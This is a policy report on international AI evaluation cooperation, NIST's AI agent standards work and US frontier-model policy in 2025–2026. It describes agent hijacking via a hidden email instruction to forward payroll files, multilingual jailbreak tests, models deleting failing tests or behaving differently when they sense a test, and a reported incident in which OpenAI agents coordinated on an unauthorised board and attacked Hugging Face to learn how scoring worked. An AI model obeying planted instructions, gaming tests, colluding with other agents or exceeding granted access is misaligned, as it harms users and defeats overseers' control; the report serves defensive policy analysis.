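Members argued about the network's name in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver during a machine learning conference. The main account is THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, a Korean trade report. The United States proposed replacing "Safety" with "Standards" and Britain proposed "Security", each borrowing from its own institute's new name. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name, and the members put off the decision until December. This is a single report of a closed meeting, and it gets the month of the Paris summit wrong, but it is consistent with the members' eventual choice of a name that contains none of the three words.

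Members also elected Oliver Ilott, the director of the British institute, as the next chair. The United States had chaired the network since its launch, but nobody had filled the post after Elizabeth Kelly resigned from the American institute.

In the first week of December, the members confirmed the group's new name in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS research conference. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as "Network Coordinator". Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change on 8 December in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, and the British government confirmed it the next day in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and did not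 mention any disagreement.

NIST published the American account in February 2026 as *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI had hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, when the unit was still the AI Safety Institute, and left out the network's original name. It justified American membership with the AI Action Plan's language on diplomatic bodies, including the aim to "counter authoritarian influence". China isn't a member, so NIST presumably meant that the ten members should agree on methods before others do.

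The United States thus gave up the chair but stayed in the network and hosted its most important meeting of the year.

### What the members tested together

In a joint test, members translate the same tasks into their own languages, give them to the same models and compare how each member scores the answers. They do this more to improve testing methods than to rank models.

The network has published reports on three such exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports to work out what each member did in the exercises. The table combines its findings with the network's later documents.

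| Work | Published | Who led | American part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot joint test | November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Joint lead |
| Test of safeguards in ten languages | February 2025 | Singapore | Unclear |
| Test of AI agents | July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), Britain (cybersecurity) | None |
| Statement on evaluation practice | February 2026 | All members, from the San Diego meeting | Host, with its own draft guidance as a model |
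| First best-practice document | July 2026 | Britain as coordinator | Main existing text behind it (NIST AI 800-2) |

For the language test, Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on questions about crime, privacy and intellectual property and on attempted jailbreaks. Members translated over 6,000 prompts. Another language model graded the answers, and human annotators checked its grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, with every language within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In several languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions.

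The sources disagree on whether the United States took part in this exercise. Vij and colleagues do not list it among the participants, whereas Adan and colleagues say it missed only the third exercise. The report came out on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened and less than three weeks after Trump ordered a review of work done under Biden's AI order.

The third exercise dealt with agents. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages on 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. The agents used simulated tools, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe three kinds of task:

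- The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. The agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent reads contains a hostile instruction. The agent should ignore the instruction and not refuse the task.
- The user asks for something harmless but unclear or risky, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contains a password. The agent should ask, or leave the password out.

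Refusing a harmless task outright counted as a failure, so a model could not score well by refusing every task. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Britain led the cybersecurity part, and the European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The third kind of task comes closest to loss of control because it involves no malicious person, but the agent fails there through carelessness or misunderstanding. The agent would not benefit from deceiving or resisting its user in any of the three kinds of task.

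The American absence is surprising because the center was already studying agent hijacking, which the second kind of task tests. Seven months later, the United States started its own standards initiative for AI agents.

### From joint tests to written guidance

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues reported finding no published joint exercise after the agent test. The network has turned to documenting how to evaluate models.

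The network's first product was a joint statement in February 2026, which the UK AI Security Institute published as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed on eight points, including that evaluators should state what they are testing before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, give the uncertainty of their results, and consider different languages and cultures. These are sound rules that few competent testers would dispute.

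Members left five questions open. One was whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are accounts of how the thing measured could lead to real-world harm. The AI Safety Institute had built its draft misuse guidance on such models. By 2026 members agreed only that some evaluations measure risk and others, such as public benchmarks, do not. Another open question was how much to publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

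The center's influence is easiest to see here. NIST wrote that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and named AI 800-2, the center's draft on automated evaluations. At a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network (NAAIMES) completed its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide cites AI 800-2 as the most notable of the texts it built on and links to the initial public draft, so NIST had probably not issued a final version by then. Although Americans had played no part in the network's latest joint test, they had supplied much of the method for its members' future tests. A NIST text that nine partners have already worked from would also have a better start in SC 42 than one that no partners had used.

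The guide is for organisations that test other people's models. Under one typical instruction, evaluators who adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance should divide the test questions into three separate sets: a handful to explore with, 70 to 80% for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to the same questions they use for the final score, which would make it too high.

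The guide omits much of what matters for frontier risk, including red-teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of human uplift. It also omits propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and which any serious test for loss of control would need. It does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who finds that a model is very good at hacking gets no advice on whether that is a reason to delay its release. The members may address some of these topics later, and they have named agents as the next priority.

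Loss of control does appear in the guide indirectly, among the faults that can spoil a result. Models may cheat, for instance by deleting a check that their code fails. They may also behave differently when something in the task suggests a test, and the members warn that a model can notice this without mentioning it. The network treats these faults as threats to the accuracy of a score, while safety researchers see a model that behaves well only when it detects a test as one of the main reasons to fear losing control. Evaluators who follow the guide will collect some of the evidence that safety researchers want, because both groups would look for this behavior in the same records.

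### Whether neutral language saved the cooperation

The British government argued that shared measurement builds the trust on which the spread of AI depends. Britain had also proposed "Security", so it had no attachment to the old name. The reaction of Japan, Singapore and South Korea is more telling, because they had reportedly opposed a change but stayed in the network. All ten members still belonged to it in July 2026.

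Members also kept their own vocabulary. Singapore and Canada still have AI Safety Institutes. In January 2026, Seah and colleagues published their report under the network's new name and described its subject as "agentic safety". The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers that three members wrote on the questions left open in February. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible about evaluations but withholding material such as datasets on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Individual members were thus still concerned with severe hazards, although the joint guide has no section on them.

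*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, takes a harsher view and accuses Britain of turning away from AI safety to align with American priorities. The article predates the renaming, and it gives more weight to names and summit statements than to the British institute's work, which still covered loss of control. The network's output is better evidence for this view. At its launch, the network prioritized synthetic content and risk assessment alongside testing. The 2026 statement and guide cover only how to test, and the joint exercises, in which members worked on particular harms, seem to have stopped.

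The neutral language probably preserved the network's membership and a common method while narrowing its subject. Members who want to cover more can work in smaller groups. The British and American institutes have written a joint paper on how to analyse evaluation logs, and in July 2025 the Korean institute was working with Britain and Singapore on deepfakes and the security of multi-agent systems.

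Smaller members have lost more, because a guide does not give them the share in the testing that a joint exercise did. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, whereas there is no record of Kenya or Canada running any. Kenya's contribution had grown from annotating answers to writing tasks, although Singapore's tools still did the scoring.

### What the United States said in New Delhi

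India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser and one of the three signatories of the AI Action Plan, led the American delegation, which included senior officials from the State and Commerce Departments.

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) was blunter about international institutions than Vance had been in Paris. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, arguing that governance must be local because people's needs differ. He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but suspected the change was mostly cosmetic, because bodies such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance still maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

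Kratsios's objection to safety was economic: he said that focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Commerce had told the center in 2025 to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as those to cybersecurity, in contrast to "speculative" ones. Kratsios did not say which safety risks he considered speculative. He did not reject all rules, saying that lack of trust was holding back the use of AI in America and that the administration wanted a national framework to protect children, intellectual property and workers and to prevent censorship.

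He also said the United States wanted its technology to work with local languages and data "rather than imposing global standards". This sits awkwardly with Commerce's stated aim of American dominance in international AI standards. The two are compatible if the dominance comes from customers choosing American products, which is how the AI Action Plan had described it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists what the delegation offered in place of global governance:

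- **National Champions Initiative.** The Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages of chips, cloud services and models that America exports.
- **Tech Prosperity Corps.** Volunteers from the Peace Corps, which sends Americans to work in developing countries, will help put AI into public services.
- **Financing.** The Treasury will start a fund at the World Bank, and several American lending agencies will add programmes for AI.
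- **AI Agent Standards Initiative.** NIST will help industry develop secure, interoperable standards for agents.

Three of the four help other countries buy or use American technology. The fourth is the center's. Kratsios presented it as a way to give the public confidence in agents, so it also supports exports.

### The declaration that Washington signed

On 21 February, the day after Kratsios spoke, India released the New Delhi declaration with the United States among the signatories. Malay Mail (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed. The list later published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. It includes China and Britain, which, like the United States, had refused to sign in Paris.

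| Subject | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI should be "safe" as well as secure; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | "Safety" does not appear; AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| Misleading content | Promise to keep addressing it | Not mentioned |
| Governance | Coordinated internationally, with support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Voluntary platforms, "while respecting national sovereignty" |
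| Companies | Innovation without market concentration | Support for "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Energy | Sustainability, with an observatory on AI's energy use | Energy-efficient systems |
| United States and Britain | Did not sign | Signed |

The Indian declaration omits most of what the administration probably disliked in the Paris text. It is much closer to the American position, which had hardly changed, as Kratsios's speech shows. Outsiders cannot tell whether American negotiators asked for these changes or whether India would have written the same declaration anyway, since it wanted wide support and had its own interest in spreading AI.

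Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants in the summit, suggests the signature may be a sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new institutions. That is plausible, but signing a declaration without concrete commitments takes little effort. The center's work in the institutes' network is better evidence for the same conclusion, because it took staff time and produced guidance that others use.

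The companies' promises had also changed. The first of two voluntary commitments for AI developers was to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention the coordination that earlier summits had attempted.

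The New Delhi summit addressed frontier risk outside its declaration. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, presented the International AI Safety Report, an expert panel's review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, including tests for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act when a model crosses a threshold. Brookings concluded that safety was persisting as a practical problem for testing and standards. The agent initiative was the only American programme announced in New Delhi that treated safety as this kind of problem.

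## February 2026 onward: AI agents become the main US standards topic

NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, three days before Kratsios presented it in New Delhi. An AI agent is a model combined with software that gives it tools to act on the world, for example by sending an email, changing a database or buying a ticket. The 2024 standards plan had no entry for agents. By 2026 the topic suited an administration that wanted standards to help sell American technology, because companies were already selling agents and security worries were holding customers back.

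### The initiative and its documents

In NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative has three pillars. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme's web page, gives more detail on each:

- For industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. It also works with other agencies to bring more participants into international standards bodies and keep the American lead there.
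- For open protocols, NIST looks for barriers that stop agents from working together, and the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source software.
- For research, NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that protocol designers and consumers can use.

NIST wrote that it was "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", but it used only the word "leadership" when discussing standards bodies. That is milder than Commerce's June 2025 aim of dominating international AI standards. The milder wording is probably a matter of drafting, since that aim still appears in the center's mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which dates from after the autumn renaming.

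ANSI relayed the announcement a day later in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), but this did not commit the companies in its advisory group to anything.

Part of the work had begun before the launch. On 8 January the center published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with comments due by 9 March. On 5 February NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do, with comments due by 2 April. The center also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what was keeping particular industries from using AI, especially agents.

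In New Delhi, Austin Mayron, the center's acting director, named the industries as health care, education and finance. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026), he said the 2025 renaming had "signaled a shift away from safety principles, more towards standards and innovation". He was describing the administration's emphasis, but under the law the center had cited in its January request, NIST still supports best practices for AI systems, "including their safety and robustness to adversarial attacks".

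### Hijacking, delegation and interoperability

Agent hijacking starts with text that an agent reads during an ordinary task. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise her unread email, and one message contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI system to forward the latest payroll file to an outside address. The model receives both the manager's request and the message as text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from content it should summarise. If it follows the hidden instruction, it sends the file using access the manager gave it, so the attacker doesn't have to break in.

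Developers can train a model to rank its user's instructions above text it finds elsewhere, which helps but does not always work. They can also put a check outside the model, such as a few lines of ordinary code that could block payroll files from leaving the company, whatever the model's output.

Delegation raises another question: how does an agent get permission to act for a person? The quickest way is to give the agent the person's password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, called this the most pressing security threat to agents, ahead of any new technical exploit. When an agent logs in as its user, every record names the user, so an investigator cannot tell whether the user or the agent made a transfer.

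A better arrangement uses OAuth, an existing standard for granting limited access. An employee who wants an agent to book a trip approves its access to her calendar and a travel site. A server then issues a token, a digital pass that can state what its holder may do and when the permission ends. The agent presents the token with each request, the travel site checks it, and the log shows an agent acting for that employee. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the NCCoE's concept paper, proposes building on OAuth and other existing standards.

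Some of their questions have no easy answer. Security engineers try to give every program "least privilege", the smallest set of permissions its job requires, but nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. An agent may also combine documents its user is allowed to read into an answer the user is not allowed to have. Asking the user to approve each step doesn't solve the problem either. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two people who helped write the concept paper, warns that people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading.

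Interoperability means that agents, tools and data sources from different makers can work together. Connecting ten companies' agents to ten online services takes 100 connectors if each pair needs its own. With a common protocol, it takes 20 implementations, one for each agent and each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. It already relies on OAuth for permissions, so a decision about identity also affects which products can work together.

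These goals can conflict, because each additional source an agent can read gives an attacker another place to hide an instruction. The NCCoE avoided the hardest version of this conflict by limiting its first project to agents inside a single enterprise, such as those that write software or analyse security data. It left agents from untrusted outside sources for later, although a shopping agent will often have to deal with such agents.

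### What respondents asked for

The center received over 80 substantive comments on its request, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington. The NCCoE's concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the conference programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk by one of the concept paper's authors.

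Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing guidance. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations wanted it to add material on agents to the AI RMF and its catalogue of security controls rather than write a separate framework. Respondents broadly agreed that instructions hidden in data were the greatest threat, and many did not trust models to resist them. Two research organisations cited attacks that adapt to a defence and get past it more than 90% of the time. Wallsten and Lam report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, joined the AI search company Perplexity and others in asking for at least one fixed control outside the model.

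Other requests followed from what agents are allowed to do:

- Identity companies such as Okta wanted each agent to have its own credentials, which an administrator could revoke at machine speed.
- Docusign and others wanted human approval to depend on the stakes. Docusign's example was an agent that renews a $1 million contract with no checkpoint.
- Princeton researchers wanted standard tests of reliability. They argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, or between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000.
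- The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed a technical design for overseeing agents while they run, intervening and reporting incidents. In Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), it also asked for a standard way to decide who gets access to advanced cyber capabilities.

Some of these answers reflect what the respondents sell. A company that sells identity services is likely to see agent security as an identity problem. Several respondents offered their own designs as the foundation, and Wallsten and Lam warn that the owner of whichever design NIST picks could gain a lasting advantage. The App Association, which represents small developers, was the only respondent to raise competition directly. It feared that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind would shut out its members.

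Japan's national body for SC 42 also responded. A foreign delegation had little reason to answer an American agency's request unless it expected the results to matter in international work, so the response is some evidence that members of the committee follow NIST's guidance on agents.

NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) in May as AI 800-5. It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, that these threats slow adoption, and that established cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help people share information and promote standards.

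By late 2026 the initiative had produced more preparatory material than finished guidelines. The NCCoE had released a summary of the comments on its concept paper, an online resource hub and the blog post. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had adopted the administration's new vocabulary and referred to "SI agents". The project was still taking comments, and the NCCoE had replaced fixed comment periods with rolling ones, which lets it publish in instalments. It plans to finish with a practice guide that includes a working example. Galluzzo was due to speak about NIST's next steps on 10 November. The main finished guidance on agent behaviour was the October set of incident practices for frontier developers.

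### Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

In its January request, NIST concentrated on risks that come from having a model inside the agent and set aside ordinary software flaws. It listed attacks on the model, such as hidden instructions or poisoned training data, and deliberately planted backdoors. It also listed models that nobody has tampered with but whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems, such as those that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, as when an agent that should make a program pass its tests deletes the tests.

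The request was a notable change from the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse, which covered only deliberate harm. The center included misaligned behaviour in the request and told respondents that it did not want feedback on people who misuse agents to carry out cyberattacks. It could leave this out because the draft guidance, which it cited, already covered misuse. Although its name no longer included the word "safety", the center was asking the public about a central safety problem, and it did so before the serious agent incidents of 2026.

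The table applies the request and the NCCoE's identity project to six cases.

| Case | Who intends harm? | Does the request cover it? | Does the identity project cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page tells a shopping agent to send its user's card details elsewhere | An outsider | Yes | Yes, among its questions on prompt injection |
| A supplier hides a trigger in a model | The supplier | Yes | Not mentioned |
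| An agent deletes tests so that a program appears to pass | Nobody | Yes, as a threat to integrity | Partly, by limiting what the agent can delete |
| An agent finds a forgotten password and uses it to finish a job | Nobody | Yes | Yes, as a reason to manage credentials better |
| A user tells an agent to attack another company | The user | No | No |
| An agent with permission to buy supplies makes a foolish purchase within its limits | Nobody | Probably not | Only by recording who authorised it |

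In NIST's blog post, staff members Fisher and Galluzzo wrote that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a weakness or pick up an abandoned credential to gain more access. The initiative therefore does address agents that exceed their authority, even when no attacker is involved.

The center addresses this less directly in the request's questions, none of which mentions misaligned objectives or specification gaming. It asked about human approvals, limits on where an agent can act, ways to undo its actions and methods of monitoring it. Answers on any of these would help whatever causes an agent to misbehave. For example, an agent without access to the payroll file can't read it, whether it is following a hidden instruction or its own bad plan.

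The cause matters much more for testing. A hijacking test needs a planted instruction, whereas a test for misaligned behaviour has to make a forbidden shortcut available and check whether the agent takes it unprompted. The center asked how developers could anticipate, identify and assess threats but did not ask about this difference, so respondents could answer fully while discussing only attackers, and many did, judging by Wallsten and Lam's overview.

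A few responses went further. *Agent Security RFI* asks for government help with oversight and technical controls, and points out that an organisation using an agent has to trust the agent's judgment as well as its execution. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) welcomed NIST's plan to write guidelines. The institute works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, and the request about security gave it an opportunity to raise them.

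There is a good case that agent security can bring loss-of-control topics into standards. Security engineers don't rely on good intentions. The telecommunications company Ericsson told NIST to treat agents as "new insiders", meaning that a network should keep checking them as it would an employee who might turn against the company. AI control researchers make much the same assumption about models. A standard that requires limited permissions, reliable logs, an outside control and a way to stop an agent would help with loss of control even if it were written only with criminals in mind. It would also get through a committee much more easily than a standard about AI systems escaping human control.

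Permissions address only part of the problem, however. As a reader commented under the blog post, they limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. An agent could also gain authority legitimately, through a series of reasonable-sounding requests that a tired user approves. Because the log entries would be correct and the tokens valid, security standards would be much slower to expose this agent than one that stole a password.

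Incident response has a similar gap. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If an agent wipes a customer database using access its owner gave it, there has been no break-in, and a response team may not know whether it is responsible for handling the loss. Speakers at NIST's May workshop on AI incidents took different approaches to this problem. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) used a definition in which an AI system is the victim or target. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, listed "unauthorized decisions" among unintentional failures. NIST's decision on whether to write the second part of its incident handbook, on malfunctions and misuse, will show which view it prefers.

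Some failures that involve no attacker come from incompetence. ExecutiveGov reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, had warned in November 2025 that very capable models can fail at basic tasks, and that one such error can spread through an automated process. A reliability standard would help with such errors, but it would not show whether an agent hides what it has done, because an agent can be both reliable and deceptive.

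### Standards and the pace of industry protocols

A common objection to this approach is that industry will settle the matter before formal standards are finished. Companies are already connecting agents to their systems, while an ISO/IEC project that began on the day NIST announced the initiative could run until February 2029 before reaching the usual time limit. According to Digital Watch's summary, Danielle Gilliam-Moore of Salesforce made a version of this argument in New Delhi and wanted government ministries to fill the gaps that slow ISO processes leave.

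NIST has partly accepted the objection. Its second pillar includes direct work on protocols, and Booth and colleagues planned from the start to use what companies had already adopted. They noted that MCP follows a draft of the next version of OAuth, so the standard it relies on is still changing. Most of the standards they list come from internet and industry groups rather than ISO or IEC. National votes count for little in those groups, and American companies are strong there without help from ANSI. If agent identity becomes an international standard, SC 42 may have little part in writing it.

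Wallsten and Lam worry about the opposite mistake. They argue that a voluntary NIST document can become compulsory in practice when courts use it to judge negligence, agencies write it into contracts and insurers ask about it. An early choice could then lock in one design before anyone knows whether it is the best. This concern is reasonable for identity and protocols, where companies compete and a common design has an owner. It is a weaker reason to delay tests, since an evaluator can run the same test on products with different designs.

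Companies have a commercial reason to agree on protocols, because their products sell better if they connect to others. They have less reason to agree on how to test whether an agent takes forbidden shortcuts or conceals them, and a poor score could drive customers away. The market is unlikely to produce a common way of running these tests by itself, so a formal standard for them would be unlikely to lag behind an industry one.

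## April to December 2026: White House control and the change to "super intelligence"

The agent initiative gave the center a topic that companies wanted and the administration liked to advertise, but the center's own position was less secure. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, and by the autumn White House officials were taking over supervision of its senior staff.

### Two directors and three new agreements

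Collin Burns led CAISI for four days in April. The administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February because the company would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a June Wall Street Journal article, reports that Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, that the White House asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the feud with the company for his removal.

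Chris Fall took over the same month. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The center tests models before and after their release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure a model's capabilities as well as its refusals.

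By then the center had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on models that the public has never used. Most of the results probably stayed with the developers and the government.

### The June order on frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a new way of examining the most capable models. It has three steps:

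1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process that measures advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
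3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among other offices, but Commerce does not lead any of the steps. The order does not mention CAISI.

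| | CAISI's agreements | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The center, inside NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director decides which models qualify |
| Capabilities tested | Those relevant to national security, with cyber, biological and chemical risks as the main examples | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Secrecy | Results mostly private; some testing in classified settings | Classified from the start |
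| Access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Duty on companies | None | None |

The order did not stop the center from testing for biological uplift, but only a model's hacking skill can make it a covered frontier model. The threshold also does not measure whether a model hacks without being asked.

Secrecy also affects standards work, because a committee such as SC 42 has to show a test method to all its members, including China, before they can vote on it. The center could share its draft guidance on automated evaluations with nine partner countries because the guidance is public, but a classified benchmark can't leave the government. If the NSA becomes the main judge of cyber capability, Americans will have less to offer an international committee on the frontier risk that is easiest to measure. This is a prediction about incentives, and no published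 committee document confirms it yet.

The promise of no permits also had limits in practice. Straight Arrow News reported that later in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic end foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's strongest models.

### A halt in publishing, with an exception

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The center kept testing models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down the May announcement of the three agreements. A national security memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the center.

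The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman replied only that the whole administration was working closely together. The sources described a dispute with at least three sides. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials complained that the order gave work the center was already doing to a new group, and OpenAI argued for preserving the center's powers. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, feared that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the release of new models.

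The center's web page at NIST lists an assessment that does not fit the report of a complete halt. It covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released on 16 June, six days after the Journal's report. Its title still uses the name CAISI, so the center probably issued it before the autumn renaming. The instruction may have been temporary, or the center may have been slow to follow it. But in August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and the Associated Press was still describing a halt in November.

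A selective halt explains more of the evidence. The AI Action Plan told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and an unflattering comparison with American products suited the administration. Publishing results on an American model could embarrass its developer or show foreign intelligence services what the model can do. Officials who wanted to control information about American models had little reason to suppress a report on GLM-5.2. The center also kept publishing methods, releasing its draft on measuring uplift for comment on 24 November.

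If that reading is right, the halt did less damage to standards work than the headlines suggest. Committees base standards on methods, which the center still publishes. However, they lose evidence on whether the methods work on the most capable models, because the best of those are American.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Fall confirmed his resignation on 20 July after three months as director. The next day OpenAI disclosed that its AI had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source machine-learning models and tools. At a House science committee hearing on 22 July, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the event a "loss of control at OpenAI", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte sponsors the bill that would write the center into law, so he had a reason to stress the danger. He still used a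 term that the White House had left out of the AI Action Plan's list of frontier risks.

METR (August 2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave a fuller account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* than early reports, which had described one rogue model. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills and believed it had isolated them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. This is a form of specification gaming, which the center had listed in January among the security risks of agents that nobody has tampered with.

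The June order was a poor fit for a case like the July attack on Hugging Face. An NSA benchmark might have measured how well the agents could hack, but their developer, OpenAI, was already running that kind of test when they escaped from it. Section 4 of the order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents" for unlawful access. That section is written for cases in which a person wanted the break-in, and OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face.

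The incident also made it easier to count loss of control among the "demonstrable risks" in the center's 2025 mandate. Because a real company had been attacked, sceptics could no longer dismiss all the evidence as contrived tests.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes the agreement as voluntary and legally unenforceable. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

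Both promises deal with unintended behaviour. An auditor who checks whether a system does what its designers meant is asking the central question of AI safety research, and the clause on hacking describes what had happened to Hugging Face. Although the president who signed the Accord called warnings about AI a "hoax", it goes further on unintended behaviour than the Biden-era draft guidance, AI 800-1, which covered only deliberate misuse.

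The Accord leaves the auditors' methods open, whereas the AI Safety Institute described the steps a developer should take. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance, according to an Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance presented the agreement as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If auditors are to reach comparable conclusions about six companies, somebody will have to write a common method. NIST is an obvious candidate, and its October practices for incidents with frontier agents cover part of what such a method would need.

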